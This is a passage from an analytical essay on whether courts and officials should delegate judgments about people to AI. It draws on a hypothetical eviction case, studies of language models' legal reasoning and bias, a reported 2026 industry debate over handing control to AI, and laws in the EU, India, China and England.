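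If justice is the right explanation, it supports having judges who can object to a law, but it supports open objection much more than silent objection. This is a problem for any plan to teach machines to rule like people by training them on judicial opinions. If judges leave their real reasons out of their opinions, a machine that matched their rulings would also have to leave the real reasons out of its explanations. Posner and Saran think a democracy could hardly accept such a machine, and it is fair to ask why anyone should accept the same concealment from a judge.

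### The letter and the purpose of a rule

Pell violated the text of the sixty-night clause but not its purpose, which was to stop people from keeping flats they did not use. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) tested whether models can distinguish violating a rule's text from violating its purpose. In one example, a restaurant bans dogs to stop unruly pets from disturbing its customers. A man who brings in an unruly dog violates both the text and the purpose, and a man without an animal violates neither. A blind man with a well-trained guide dog violates only the text, and a man with a badly behaved monkey violates only the purpose.

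Earlier studies found that people consider both a rule's text and its purpose when they decide whether someone broke it, and that models give similar answers. But the examples were already on the internet, so the models might have memorised them. Nunes and colleagues therefore wrote new examples after the models' training cutoffs, and gave the old and new examples to 115 people and to four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Text and purpose influenced every model's answers to both sets.

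Nunes and colleagues had designed the new examples to match the old ones exactly, but people unexpectedly gave the text slightly less weight in the new set, and so did all four models. This is the best evidence against memorisation, because the models must have responded to a difference in wording that neither the researchers nor, presumably, the participants could have named. In a second experiment with four newer models, text and purpose still influenced the models' judgments after changes to the instructions and a reversal of the answer scale.

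People rely more on a rule's purpose when they have only four seconds to answer, and more on its text when they must wait 15 seconds. Telling a model that it has four seconds does not change how long it computes, so Nunes and colleagues expected a model with a real grasp of rules to ignore the remark. GPT-4o and a Llama model ignored it. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash shifted in the same direction as people, possibly because they were imitating published results. Other models shifted in ways that people do not. The evidence that models understand rules is therefore good for text and purpose but mixed for time pressure.

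In a further experiment, five recent models reasoned for longer or shorter periods. The length of reasoning made no detectable difference to three of them, including GPT-5.5. Claude Sonnet 5 gave a little less weight to the text when it reasoned for longer.

If GPT-4o can recognise a rule's purpose, as these findings suggest, its formalism as a judge is not simply an inability to look beyond the words. But a model that recognises the purpose may still find that Pell broke the rule. When a person violated only the text, as she did, Claude 3 Opus answered that the person had broken the rule in 89 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the remark about time. Gemini Pro did so in 54 to 70 per cent. A city choosing between these models would also be choosing how to read its statutes, probably without knowing it.

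Whether someone broke a rule is also a narrower question than what should happen next. Most people would probably say that Pell broke the sixty-night rule but should keep her home. Nunes and colleagues asked only whether a rule was broken, so a model that gave the same answers as people might still rule in favor of evicting her.

### What counts as reasonable

If the legislature had let tenants stay away for a "reasonable" time, a court would have had to decide how long that was. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) compared 26 models with 500 people on 25 questions about quantities, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. Half the people gave the amount they thought reasonable, and the other half gave the amount they thought ideal. Each model gave its estimate of a reasonable amount 20 times.

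The models' answers mostly fell within the range of people's answers, which is impressive for such a vague standard. But the models agreed with one another far more than people did. For example, nearly all gave 24 hours for the landlord's notice. Patel and colleagues describe this as treating a standard like a rule, and GPT-5 may have done the same with South Dakota law.

Some of the differences also had a direction. The models tended to be more generous than people to governments and companies.

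| Question | People's median answer | Models' median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Days the government may detain an immigrant before removal | 10 | 90 |
| Weeks a person may wait for a criminal trial | 6 | 12 |
| Months an employer may bar a former employee from working for competitors | 6 | 12 |
| Share of profits a carmaker should spend on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |

The models typically allowed detention to last nine times as long as people did, which makes it hard to accept Patel and colleagues' claim that no typical answer from the models was wildly different from the human one. They did not design the questions to detect bias, however, and the models may have been repeating legal rules. American immigration law sets a 90-day period for removing someone after a final order, and several states require landlords to give 24 hours' notice. If the models were repeating such rules, they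 answered a question about what is reasonable with what is usual or legal, which is a formalist's mistake. That mistake would matter a great deal in court, because judges use the reasonableness standard partly to decide whether usual practice is good enough.

The models' answers were also slightly closer to those of men than of women, and slightly closer to those of white, older and more educated people than of others. Patel and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025, gave them no facts about a particular case, and told them not to show their reasoning. The same models might do better with a full case file and two lawyers' arguments. But Pell's landlord is a city, so a court that planned to use a machine in her case should first test it for bias towards governments.

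People's answers varied much more than the models', and not all of that variation is noise. Tenants and landlords may disagree about what notice is reasonable because they have had different experiences of renting. A jury includes some of that disagreement and makes its members argue about it. Twenty-six models that all answer "24 hours" provide very little disagreement to discuss, even if 24 hours is a sensible answer.

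### The skills that the experiments leave out

One objection to machine judges is that AI lacks all the core skills of judging: the social skills to establish the facts, the legal skills to assess them, and the ability to justify the result. On this view, machines lack these skills because of what they are, so better models will lack them too. Producing a text that reads like a judicial opinion would not show that a machine can judge, because it matters how and why a judge reached her decision.

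The experiments count against the claim that machines have no legal skill at all. GPT-5 received a long file with two opposing briefs, chose the law that the experimenters thought correct, and explained its choice clearly every time. The models that Nunes and colleagues tested distinguished a rule's purpose from its text in examples they could not have seen before. Someone who still denies that machines have legal skill must mean something other than reaching sound results for relevant reasons. She may mean that a machine does not really understand the law or treat it as binding. That is a serious claim, but it repeats the one about self-commitment and rationale, and calling it a missing skill adds no evidence for it.

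The two judging experiments don't address the objection about fact-finding, because in both someone else had already settled the facts. No model had to decide whether Rodgers was lying about his speed or whether a frightened witness had more to tell. Pell's case might depend on that kind of judgment, since the neighbour only half remembers a light in the window. Judge Renner could ask her what she was doing that evening and notice what made her hesitate. The results therefore give a city much better reason to trust a machine with the law on appeal than with the evidence at a trial.

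The experiments also limited judges and machines to two answers in each task. In one they could uphold or reverse a conviction, and in another they could choose Kansas or Nebraska. Renner has more options. She could rule for the city and urge the legislature to amend the clause, look for an exception and defend it in public, or stand aside. A judge's choice among such options partly reveals her conscience, and experiments that allow only two answers miss this.

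A better experiment would use statutes ranging from mildly unfair to monstrous, some with a lawful way to avoid the unjust result and some without. It would let every judge, human or machine, write that the law required a result and that the result was wrong. Researchers could then see whether a machine that applied a damages cap without comment would also send a person back to slavery without comment, or whether it would object at some point. They would have to test the newest models, since developers have already replaced GPT-4o and GPT-5, and give the human judges more than an hour.

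## What each view allows people to delegate, and who answers for it

Even with good test results, a city would have to decide how much of Dora Pell's case to give to a machine. Delegated judgment is an evaluative decision about people that one party hands to another person or a machine. Five degrees of delegation matter here.

1. **The machine finds material.** It searches the file and the case law, and Judge Renner reads what it finds.
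2. **It drafts.** Renner decides the case, and the machine writes an opinion for her to edit.
3. **It recommends.** It proposes a ruling with reasons, and Renner decides.
4. **It decides subject to appeal.** Its order stands unless Pell asks a person to review it.
5. **It decides finally.**

The table shows roughly what someone who held each view could accept from present systems in a court.

| View | Finds | Drafts | Recommends | Decides, with appeal | Decides finally |
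|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A judge must bind herself to the law | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she agrees for her own reasons | No | No |
| Judging takes conscience | Yes, if she can look further | Yes | Yes, once she has formed a view | Only where a rule settles the case | No |
| A ruling needs a real rationale | Yes | Yes, once she has decided | Only as a forecast | No | No |
| Judging is an office among equals | Yes | Yes, as a clerk does | Yes | Small matters only | No |
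| Functionalism | Yes | Yes | Yes | If it passes the tests | If it passes stricter tests |

### Disputed entries in the table

Even delegating the search of a file can do harm if Haenni is right that judges pick out the important facts through feeling. If a summary leaves out who owned the bus, Renner has no chance to sense that the eviction is unfair. Anyone who ties judging to conscience should want her to be able to read the whole file, and sometimes to actually read it.

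Drafting can influence a judge more than its low place on the list suggests. An opinion that argues for eviction is also a recommendation to evict, and agreeing with it saves Renner an evening's work. She can guard against this by deciding first or by asking for a draft on each side. Ebrahimi Afrouzi says that judges in many jurisdictions already copy payment orders from software into their judgments, and that lawyers have every reason to object. If he is right, the signatures of these judges do not help, because they had no reasons of their own for the orders.

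He does accept traffic lights and breathalyzers. The law, not the light, requires drivers to stop at red. The program that counts Pell's nights might be the same kind of instrument. But a legislature could abuse this exception by passing a law that a tenant must leave whenever the machine outputs "leave." A sensible limit would be to let an instrument report whether a condition holds only if the law has already defined the condition. A breathalyzer meets that limit, but a machine that decided whether Pell had a "good reason" to be away would not, because it would have to work out what counts as a good reason.

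How much a functionalist would delegate depends on evidence. Volokh would let a machine decide once experts found its opinions persuasive enough. Someone might also require the machine to resist temptation and correct its own errors, but current systems differ too much for a city to assume that the one it uses can do this. For now, a careful functionalist might delegate little more than a Kantian would, though better test results would change her mind.

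### Easy cases for machines, hard cases for people

One compromise is to let machines decide easy cases and leave hard ones to people. Huq (2020) draws a similar boundary in *A Right to a Human Decision*. He thinks machine decisions are feasible where governments make a great many decisions and have enough past data to predict well, which excludes many matters that now go to trial.

Somebody still has to notice which cases are hard. Pell's case looks easy to anyone who only counts the nights. It becomes hard only when someone thinks it matters that she was in hospital and that the city put her there. The city could write a rule for sorting cases, but the drafters would miss some exceptions, as the drafters of the sixty-night clause did.

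Disagreement between a machine's repeated runs is an unreliable guide to which cases to send Renner. It would not help Pell, because a machine that applied the clause literally would evict her every time. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes considering three factors before applying such a rule to someone: individualization, uncertainty and harm. Harm is the most useful of these for sorting cases, because an official can see that Pell might lose her home without seeing that her case is hard. The city could send every eviction to a judge and leave parking fines to the machine. The drawback is that judges would hear many easy eviction cases.

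Tenants could help with the sorting too. Before any ruling, the court could write to Pell and ask whether there is anything about her absence that a person should know. But a tenant who is still in hospital may never see the letter, so the court should not treat silence as agreement.

Judges could also reread a sample of the cases the machine called easy, but this would catch rare mistakes only slowly. Suppose 20 of 1,000 cases are like Pell's, and the machine sends 15 of them, and no others, to a judge. Five mistakes remain among the other 985 cases. A judge who reread 100 of those at random would more likely than not find none of the five.

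Even perfect sorting of easy cases from hard ones would not satisfy people who see judging as an office among equals, because an eviction takes someone's home on the court's authority even when the case is easy. Judges who saw only hard cases might also lose the feel for ordinary ones that Max Rümelin thought they acquired through experience.

### Appeal to a person

Ebrahimi Afrouzi objects to relying on a right of appeal to make machine rulings safer. He argues that a full review makes the machine's ruling redundant, while a cursory one makes the appeal empty. He expects overworked or apathetic reviewers to be tempted to affirm the ruling, since the machine has already supplied a justification. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, also criticises reliance on such human checks.

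The charge of redundancy is too strong, because reviewers would consider only the appeals. If a machine decided 10,000 cases and 500 tenants appealed, judges would hear one case in twenty. Ebrahimi Afrouzi expects every loser to appeal, but appeals take time and effort, and many people who lose before human judges don't appeal. His argument has more force for tenants who lose and don't appeal, since nobody gives them a ruling with a rationale.

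Those tenants are unlikely to be a random group. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* discusses the estimated grades that replaced school examinations in 2020. Richer families are better placed to appeal, whether or not the estimate was wrong. If they won higher grades they didn't deserve while poorer students accepted grades that were too low, appeals would add errors. The essay therefore favors compulsory audits or an ombudsman to check how often a system goes wrong and whom its mistakes harm.

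Audits would protect people who never appeal, but a finding that the machine is right 97 per cent of the time would not get Pell her flat back, so she also needs an appeal. To make the appeal more than a formality, the reviewer could read the file and reach her own ruling before seeing the machine's. The court should also suspend the eviction until the review is finished.

### A human decision or a better one

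Some people go further and claim a right to a human decision from the start. Huq asks what this right could mean, since people design every system and choose its training data. He concludes that it must require a person to step in after the machine has dealt with the individual, or to replace the machine altogether.

He then examines four possible grounds for the right.

- **Accuracy.** Human decisions might be more accurate across the population, but machines can often predict with fewer errors.
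- **Participation.** People have an interest in taking part and in giving and getting reasons.
- **Individual treatment.** The state may owe each person a reasoned decision about her own case.
- **Wider effects.** Machine decisions may concentrate power or stop the law from developing. Huq takes this seriously, but doubts that scattered individuals could prevent it by each insisting on a human decision.

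He thinks none of these justifies a general right. He also denies that machines are always harder to understand than people, whose minds are opaque too. He tentatively suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the common standards of its industry. That minimum would protect nobody if the whole industry's standards were low.

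The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* builds on Huq's argument that governments should aim for better machines and not replace them with people. On this view, the state owes Pell the better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. It follows that if a machine were better than human judges at tenancy cases, Pell could demand one, and the city would wrong her by giving her Renner.

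Solove and Matsumi (2024) reply that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle, and may never be. They also warn that automated decisions rely too much on quantifiable information, which changes the decision itself. An automated decision about Pell could give too much weight to her nights away, which are easy to count, and too little to what nineteen years in one flat mean to her. Cox's doubt about whether people know which decision is better applies here too.

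These replies concern the quality of the decision. People who see judging as an office think the state also owes Pell a judge who lives under the same law and answers for the ruling. Supporters of a right to the better decision could count having such a judge as part of what makes a decision better, but then that right would sometimes be a right to a human decision.

Huq would not have given Pell's case to a machine either, because he thought machines unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component. But he based that limit on what machines could do, which he did not expect to change in the foreseeable future. Models can now tell a rule's purpose from its text, so the limit is less secure than it was in 2020. A limit based on role-reversibility would not depend on how capable machines became.

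### The responsibility gap

Suppose the machine wrongly evicts Pell. The officials who installed it can say they did not know how it worked, and the engineers can say they had no control over how the court used it. *Why is machine decision-making bad?*, a personal essay on neonvagabond.xyz, observes that both excuses have some merit. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed.

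In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) separates an agent's ability to understand norms from who is accountable for what it does. The distinction is useful because even a machine with a conscience might have no money to compensate someone it has harmed.

Compensation is only part of the problem in court, however. Litigants usually can't sue Renner over a ruling either, but she can explain her own decision and has to face criticism if she was careless. Proposals for filling the gap assign responsibility to one of three parties.

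- **The deployer** chose the machine and can switch it off. If it had to pay for every wrongful eviction, without proof of carelessness, it would have a strong reason to test the machine. But Pell's landlord is the city, which should not run a machine that rules on its own claims. An independent court would have to be the deployer.
- **The developer** knows most about the design and can repair a fault in every copy. Cox cites the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who wants robots and algorithmic agents to be traceable to their creators. It is fair to hold a developer liable for defects that it hid or should have found, but less fair if the court ignored its warnings. A developer that had to defend every ruling would also want control over the rulings, and no company should have that.
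- **The state** could run a fund that compensates people when nobody was at fault. Pell would get money without a long lawsuit. But taxpayers would bear the cost, so the officials who chose the machine would have less reason to be careful.

None of these gives Pell a person who decided her case. If Renner heard Pell and then adopted or replaced the machine's ruling, the machine would only be recommending. Renner would answer for the result, though it would be unfair to blame her for a fault she had no way of finding.

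### A benefits refusal

Officials outside the courts already delegate decisions about people to machines. In October 2013, Michigan began using the MiDAS system to handle unemployment claims. Psyche reports that by 2015 MiDAS had labelled 40,195 claims fraudulent, and that about 85 per cent of these accusations were false. When people worked with the system, about 44 per cent of the accusations were false.

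Human involvement apparently halved the error rate, unless the staff happened to get clearer cases. Psyche calls the second figure not much better than flipping a coin, which understates the staff's accuracy. If 5 per cent of claims were fraudulent, 95 per cent of accusations made by coin toss would be wrong.

The demand for a rationale carries over almost unchanged, because someone accused of fraud needs to know what she is supposed to have done. Huq discusses a laptop whose screen is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is away, can reasonably believe the screen is blue now. A friend who looks at it has a different kind of evidence, because she would have believed otherwise if the screen had been another colour. When a program flags a claimant for fraud because people like her often cheat, the accusation rests only on the owner's kind of evidence. Huq thinks that such evidence deters wrongdoing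 less well and that deterrence is the state's concern, not the individual's. But the claimant has a complaint of her own, because being honest could not have protected her.

Conscience matters less here than in court because many refusals depend on earnings and dates. Some claimants might prefer a machine. Huq suggests it could spare them some of the stigma of asking for help, much as users of the therapy program Woebot find it easier to talk to because they don't feel judged.

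The better-decision reply is therefore stronger for benefits than for Pell's eviction, but only if someone checks the decisions. Michigan had little financial reason to check, because the agency's revenue rose from $3 million to $69 million under MiDAS. A safer arrangement would let a machine make the final decision to grant a claim but only recommend refusals and accusations. Wrong grants would still cost public money, but a wrong refusal can leave a family unable to pay its rent. Huq retells the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was found only when one person took the trouble to check, which this arrangement would have required before she was refused.

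### Lethal force

An armed drone that chooses its own targets is a much harder case. The people it kills cannot appeal, so the machine either recommends an attack or makes the final decision. Only the families of those killed can be compensated.

The argument about many consciences applies fully to autonomous weapons. Soldiers may refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and a government that depends on thousands of them must consider this. A government with autonomous weapons needs far fewer people to obey. Huq adds that automation makes each use of force cheaper. He thinks there might be an obligation to keep a person involved if doing so limited the spread of drone killings without seriously harming the war effort. Role-reversibility gives less support to human control, because a pilot who steers a drone from another continent is in little danger herself.

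Functionalists can reply that a machine feels neither fear nor a desire for revenge, and might kill fewer civilians than a soldier would. If so, requiring a human decision would lead to more civilian deaths. But this would be very hard to establish, because an enemy will try to deceive the machine in ways its testers did not foresee. A system that shoots down incoming missiles is easier to justify, since it destroys an object and waiting for a person to decide could be fatal. A commander who launches a weapon that picks human targets should answer for launching it, even though she did not choose whom it killed.

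### The dispute of November 2026

The heads of AI companies argued publicly about delegation in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. She recalled that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spoken in February of turning "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He had also said that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy if adversaries deployed them first. But he said people should stay in charge of many things even if they made worse decisions.

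Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". His colleague Dean Ball had described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI would take increasing control of governments and companies. Ball explained that he meant people in the industry thought this was inevitable, not that they thought it was good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

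Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he distinguished AI governing society, which he also called a terrible idea, from AI completing a particular task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He said his views on these tasks were mixed, and that society might need to limit how autonomously AI builds its successors and slow some deployments so that people can adapt to job losses. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with his criticism of the slogans. Axios stood by Mills's report, which it had published.

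Observers disagreed about whether to believe Amodei. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and thinks other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds Amodei's reply consistent with his other public statements, and doubts that any company has a good plan for avoiding a handover if it builds superintelligence. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

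Amodei's distinction reflects two real differences. Passengers choose to ride in a driverless taxi, while Pell did not choose to go before a court. Anyone can also count a taxi's crashes, but people disagree about which ruling would be right. Amodei also wrote that society should never sacrifice legitimacy to efficiency, which for government amounts to rejecting the claim that people are entitled only to the better decision.

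But a machine that read Pell's file, wrote the opinion and issued the order would both complete a task from start to finish and exercise the state's power over someone who never agreed to it. By Amodei's own standard of legitimacy, deciding her case seems to count as governing.

The distinction is also hard to apply to many small delegations. A government could automate tenancy rulings one year, benefits the next and bail the year after, and defend each as a separate task. It might leave much of its power over individuals to machines without ever deciding to let them govern. To prevent this, a legislature would have to track everything it had delegated and be able to take decisions back, which requires keeping enough people who know how to make them.

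## Laws that reserve decisions to people, and whether those people still judge

Lawmakers have begun to bar machines from making certain judgments about people. Most of the new rules let machines search, translate or draft, but leave the decision to a person. Under such a rule, Judge Renner would have to sign the order in Dora Pell's case. But she might not have to judge the case herself, because she could sign a machine's draft after reading it for a few minutes.

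### European courts under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) sets stricter requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including those that help a judge to interpret the facts and the law or to apply the law to a case. The law firm PLMJ points out that these systems are permitted if they meet the requirements. One requirement is human oversight. The people in charge must be able to override the system, and its makers must help them stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

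The act's plainest statement about judging is in Recital 61, which allows AI to support judges but adds that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals explain a law and guide its interpretation, but they don't create duties of their own. "Human-driven" is also vague. It clearly covers a judge who studies the file, rejects the machine's draft and writes her own opinion, but it may or may not cover one who skims the draft and signs it.

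The high-risk duties do not yet apply to courts. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. A system already in use by then will have to comply only if its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if it does not. A court that installed a drafting tool today and never altered it could therefore use it for more than three and a half years before the duties applied.

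In May 2026 the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out how the Commission interprets these categories. The Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples for courts.

| What the tool does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment, even in a small claim | Yes |
| Picks precedents to fit the facts and suggests how they apply | Yes |
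| Builds a timeline of events from the evidence | No |
| Transcribes a hearing | No |
| Assigns cases by judges' workload and specialism | No |
| Checks a judge's finished draft for factual questions that she has not addressed | No |

The timeline is the most doubtful entry, because whoever makes one has to choose what goes in, yet the Commission treats it as organising material without evaluating it. Anyone who left the owner of the bus out of a timeline of Pell's absence would have made part of Renner's judgment for her.

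The last tool seems the safest, because Renner would use it after reaching a view. It could prompt her to check whether she had dealt with the neighbour's memory of a light in the window. Under the draft guidelines, it would lose its exemption if it also suggested an answer.

### "Solely" automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies well beyond courts. *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the person's express consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by EU or national law. These exceptions require safeguards,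 which may include a right to human intervention. A legislature can therefore let machines make many decisions as long as it provides safeguards.

The word "solely" creates a loophole, since an organisation could pay someone to click "approve". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores banks use when deciding on loans. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. British law now addresses the loophole directly. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This is the right test, but the definition offers little help in applying it beyond an instruction to consider how far the decision relied on profiling.

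The EU may loosen its rule on automated decisions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban and make such decisions easier. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a compromise text that appeared to drop the change. The text came from the Council, where national governments negotiate.

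The AI Act does not fill the gap for officials outside the courts. *The AI Act from the Perspective of Administrative Law* notes that the act does not directly address the use of AI in discretionary decisions, the difficulty of giving reasons for an opaque system's output, or human review before a case reaches court. A tenant or benefits claimant needs protection in all three areas.

### India's draft rules

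The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026) would reserve judging to people more firmly. They were still a draft in late November, when the Hindi news site Jagran (2026) described them. They would give judicial officers exclusive authority over "matters of law, fact and justice". Courts could not reach a ruling by algorithm alone, or use AI to score a defendant's risk of fleeing or reoffending, a defendant's eligibility for bail, or a witness's credibility, and nobody could relax these bans.

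The draft would also make an officer who used AI solely accountable for the decision. She could not defend a plainly wrong decision by saying that the system was opaque or that its output included fabrications.

Other provisions are looser. A system could advise on sentencing if the judge evaluated its advice independently. Officers would have to take reasonable care to verify AI output, but they could skip this if they recorded their reasons. The draft also creates a presumption in favour of adopting AI, so an authority would have to justify in writing any refusal to permit a tool. The presumption is understandable given India's backlog of cases, but it will put pressure on judges to use the tools.

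India's Chief Justice, Surya Kant, defended the approach in August 2026 by appealing to conscience. *AI can augment reasoning but cannot substitute judicial conscience* (The New Indian Express, 2026) takes its title from a remark he made at a meeting with a senior German judge. He said that Indian courts use AI to do legal research, translate judgments into 16 languages and answer the public's questions about cases, and that these tools do not determine outcomes. Another judge of his court, N. Kotiswar Singh, took a similar position in June, according to LiveLaw's *AI Should Assist Judges, Not Replace Human Decision-Making* (2026).

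The draft's section on human primacy refers to judgment and authority but does not mention conscience. That is probably wise, since a regulation can give a judge the final word but cannot make her search her conscience before deciding. It could, however, control when she receives a draft ruling. If a legal conscience forms only after the parties have contested the case, as Romania's Constitutional Court thought, she should not receive one before the hearing.

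### China and England

China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion in December 2022 that promotes AI throughout the courts but forbids it to replace judges, however advanced the technology becomes. Judges must make the decisions and bear responsibility for them, and they may use AI output only as a reference. They may also decline to use the tools or stop using them at any time.

Some courts had already automated substantial parts of a judge's work. *All Rise for the Honourable Robot Judge?* (Chesterman, Bennett Moses and Pagallo, 2023) describes an avatar with a synthetic voice that conducted part of a pre-trial meeting at Hangzhou's Internet Court. A district in Suzhou tested a "one-click" process that generated both the sentence and the grounds of a criminal judgment. In 2024 a court in Shenzhen introduced a system based on a large language model that helps with cases from filing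 to drafting.

A subtler tool shows judges similar past cases and issues an "abnormal judgment warning" if their proposed ruling differs too much from those cases. This could catch a corrupt or careless judge, and it might have helped in the American asylum system, where outcomes depended so much on who heard the case. But if every earlier tenant in Pell's position had lost, a ruling in her favour would set off the warning. Renner could ignore it, but she would have to explain her departure from the pattern, while a colleague who followed it would not. A judge who feared for her career might follow the pattern to avoid the warning.

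Guidance for judges in England and Wales, updated in October 2025, relies mainly on their personal responsibility for whatever goes out in their name. It suggests using AI to summarise text or prepare presentations, and advises against using it for legal analysis. Judges who follow it do not generally have to disclose that they used AI. They have never had to disclose a clerk's memo either, but AI summaries might repeat the same mistake in hundreds of cases, and litigants who don't know about the summaries cannot look for the mistake.

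### The AI arbitrator

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a private body that administers arbitrations, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes. It takes only cases that can be decided on documents alone, and both sides must agree to use it. The association developed the system with McKinsey's AI division and drew on more than 1,500 past construction awards.

The system first summarises each side's claims, and the parties can correct the summary. It then assesses the claims against the documents and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes anything she thinks is wrong, and issues the award as her own.

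This is a sensible place to start because the parties consent, nobody has to assess a frightened witness, and the dispute is usually about money. The chance to correct the summary is better than what many litigants get, since a judge rarely tells the parties how she has understood them before she rules. Under the EU's AI Act, such a system would be high-risk when the outcome of the arbitration has legal effects.

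The reviewer's role is harder to assess. If she reads the documents before the draft, she is doing what an arbitrator has always done, with help. If she starts with the draft, she may look only for mistakes that are visible on the page, and so miss facts that the draft left out.

### Does signing count as judging?

A signature can show that someone accepts responsibility for a decision without showing that she judged the matter. Chambers' *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts* describes an Indian case, *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao*, in which a trial court relied on precedents that AI had fabricated. The human judge had full authority over the ruling and would be fully accountable for it under the draft regulations, but had not weighed those precedents, because they did not exist.

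But judges have long signed opinions their clerks wrote, and few people conclude that the clerks decided the cases. Usually the judge has told the clerk what she thinks, or has questioned him until she agreed. Both a Kantian and Ebrahimi Afrouzi can accept this if the judge has made the clerk's reasons her own.

One way to tell the two kinds of signature apart is to ask what Renner would have done if the draft had been wrong. Suppose the machine had drafted an order evicting Pell and left out the owner of the bus. Renner's agreement with a sound draft is a judgment if she would have noticed that omission and stopped, but if she would have signed anyway, she added nothing except her name.

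Courts could measure whether judges still check the drafts they are given. Airport security systems insert images of weapons into the X-rays of harmless bags to check that screeners are paying attention. A court could add an occasional faulty draft to a judge's pile and intercept the order before it took effect. The arbitration association could do the same with its reviewers, and could publish how often they change a draft. That rate alone would not be enough, because a reviewer who changes nothing may be lazy or may have had nothing to correct.

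### Experiments on algorithmic advice

The best evidence from a working court comes from Dane County, Wisconsin. Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023) studied hearings at which a judge decides whether to release an arrested person and on what terms. The judge received a risk assessment with a recommendation in only some cases, selected at random. The assessment made little difference to the decisions. A later analysis of about 1,900 of these cases, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2025), found that the recommendations did not make decisions on cash bail significantly more accurate, and that following the algorithm alone would generally have been worse than relying on the judge.

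So judges in Dane County did not automatically follow the tool's recommendations, though they gained little from using it. India's draft rules would ban this kind of tool, and these results suggest that a court there would lose little from the ban.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges in Virginia took risk scores into account when sentencing, giving longer sentences to offenders with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores. But the judges were systematically lenient with young defendants, who got high scores because young people reoffend more. The judges seem to have thought that youth makes a person less blameworthy, which a forecast of reoffending does not take into account. This leniency is good evidence that they were still using their own judgment, though someone who wanted them to follow the tool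 would call it a failure of compliance. It was also part of the reason Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending. The study was not a randomised experiment, so other changes in sentencing may have affected the results.

Officials outside the courts do not seem to defer to machines automatically either. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants made a decision after seeing a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any experiment. In the second, with 904 people, participants followed advice from either source more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that they were more careful because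 of a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm in accusing parents of childcare benefit fraud. If so, officials may become less careful as memory of the scandal fades.

Advice can also change how people weigh the considerations in a decision. Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2021) had 2,140 members of the public make simulated decisions about bail and government loans. Those who saw a risk assessment gave risk more weight relative to other considerations. Seeing a score could lead a judge to do the same, even if the judge rejects the score's conclusion.

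Most of this research tests advice in the form of a number or a one-line forecast. A draft opinion is likely to be more persuasive because it gives reasons. In an experiment on moral advice, Sebastian Krügel and colleagues (2023) showed 767 Americans a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save five, along with advice from ChatGPT that argued for or against the sacrifice. People's judgments shifted towards the advice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet about 80 per cent said they would have reached the same judgment without the advice. A judge who sincerely believes that she agreed with a draft for her own reasons may therefore be mistaken, so her own account is not enough to show that she did.

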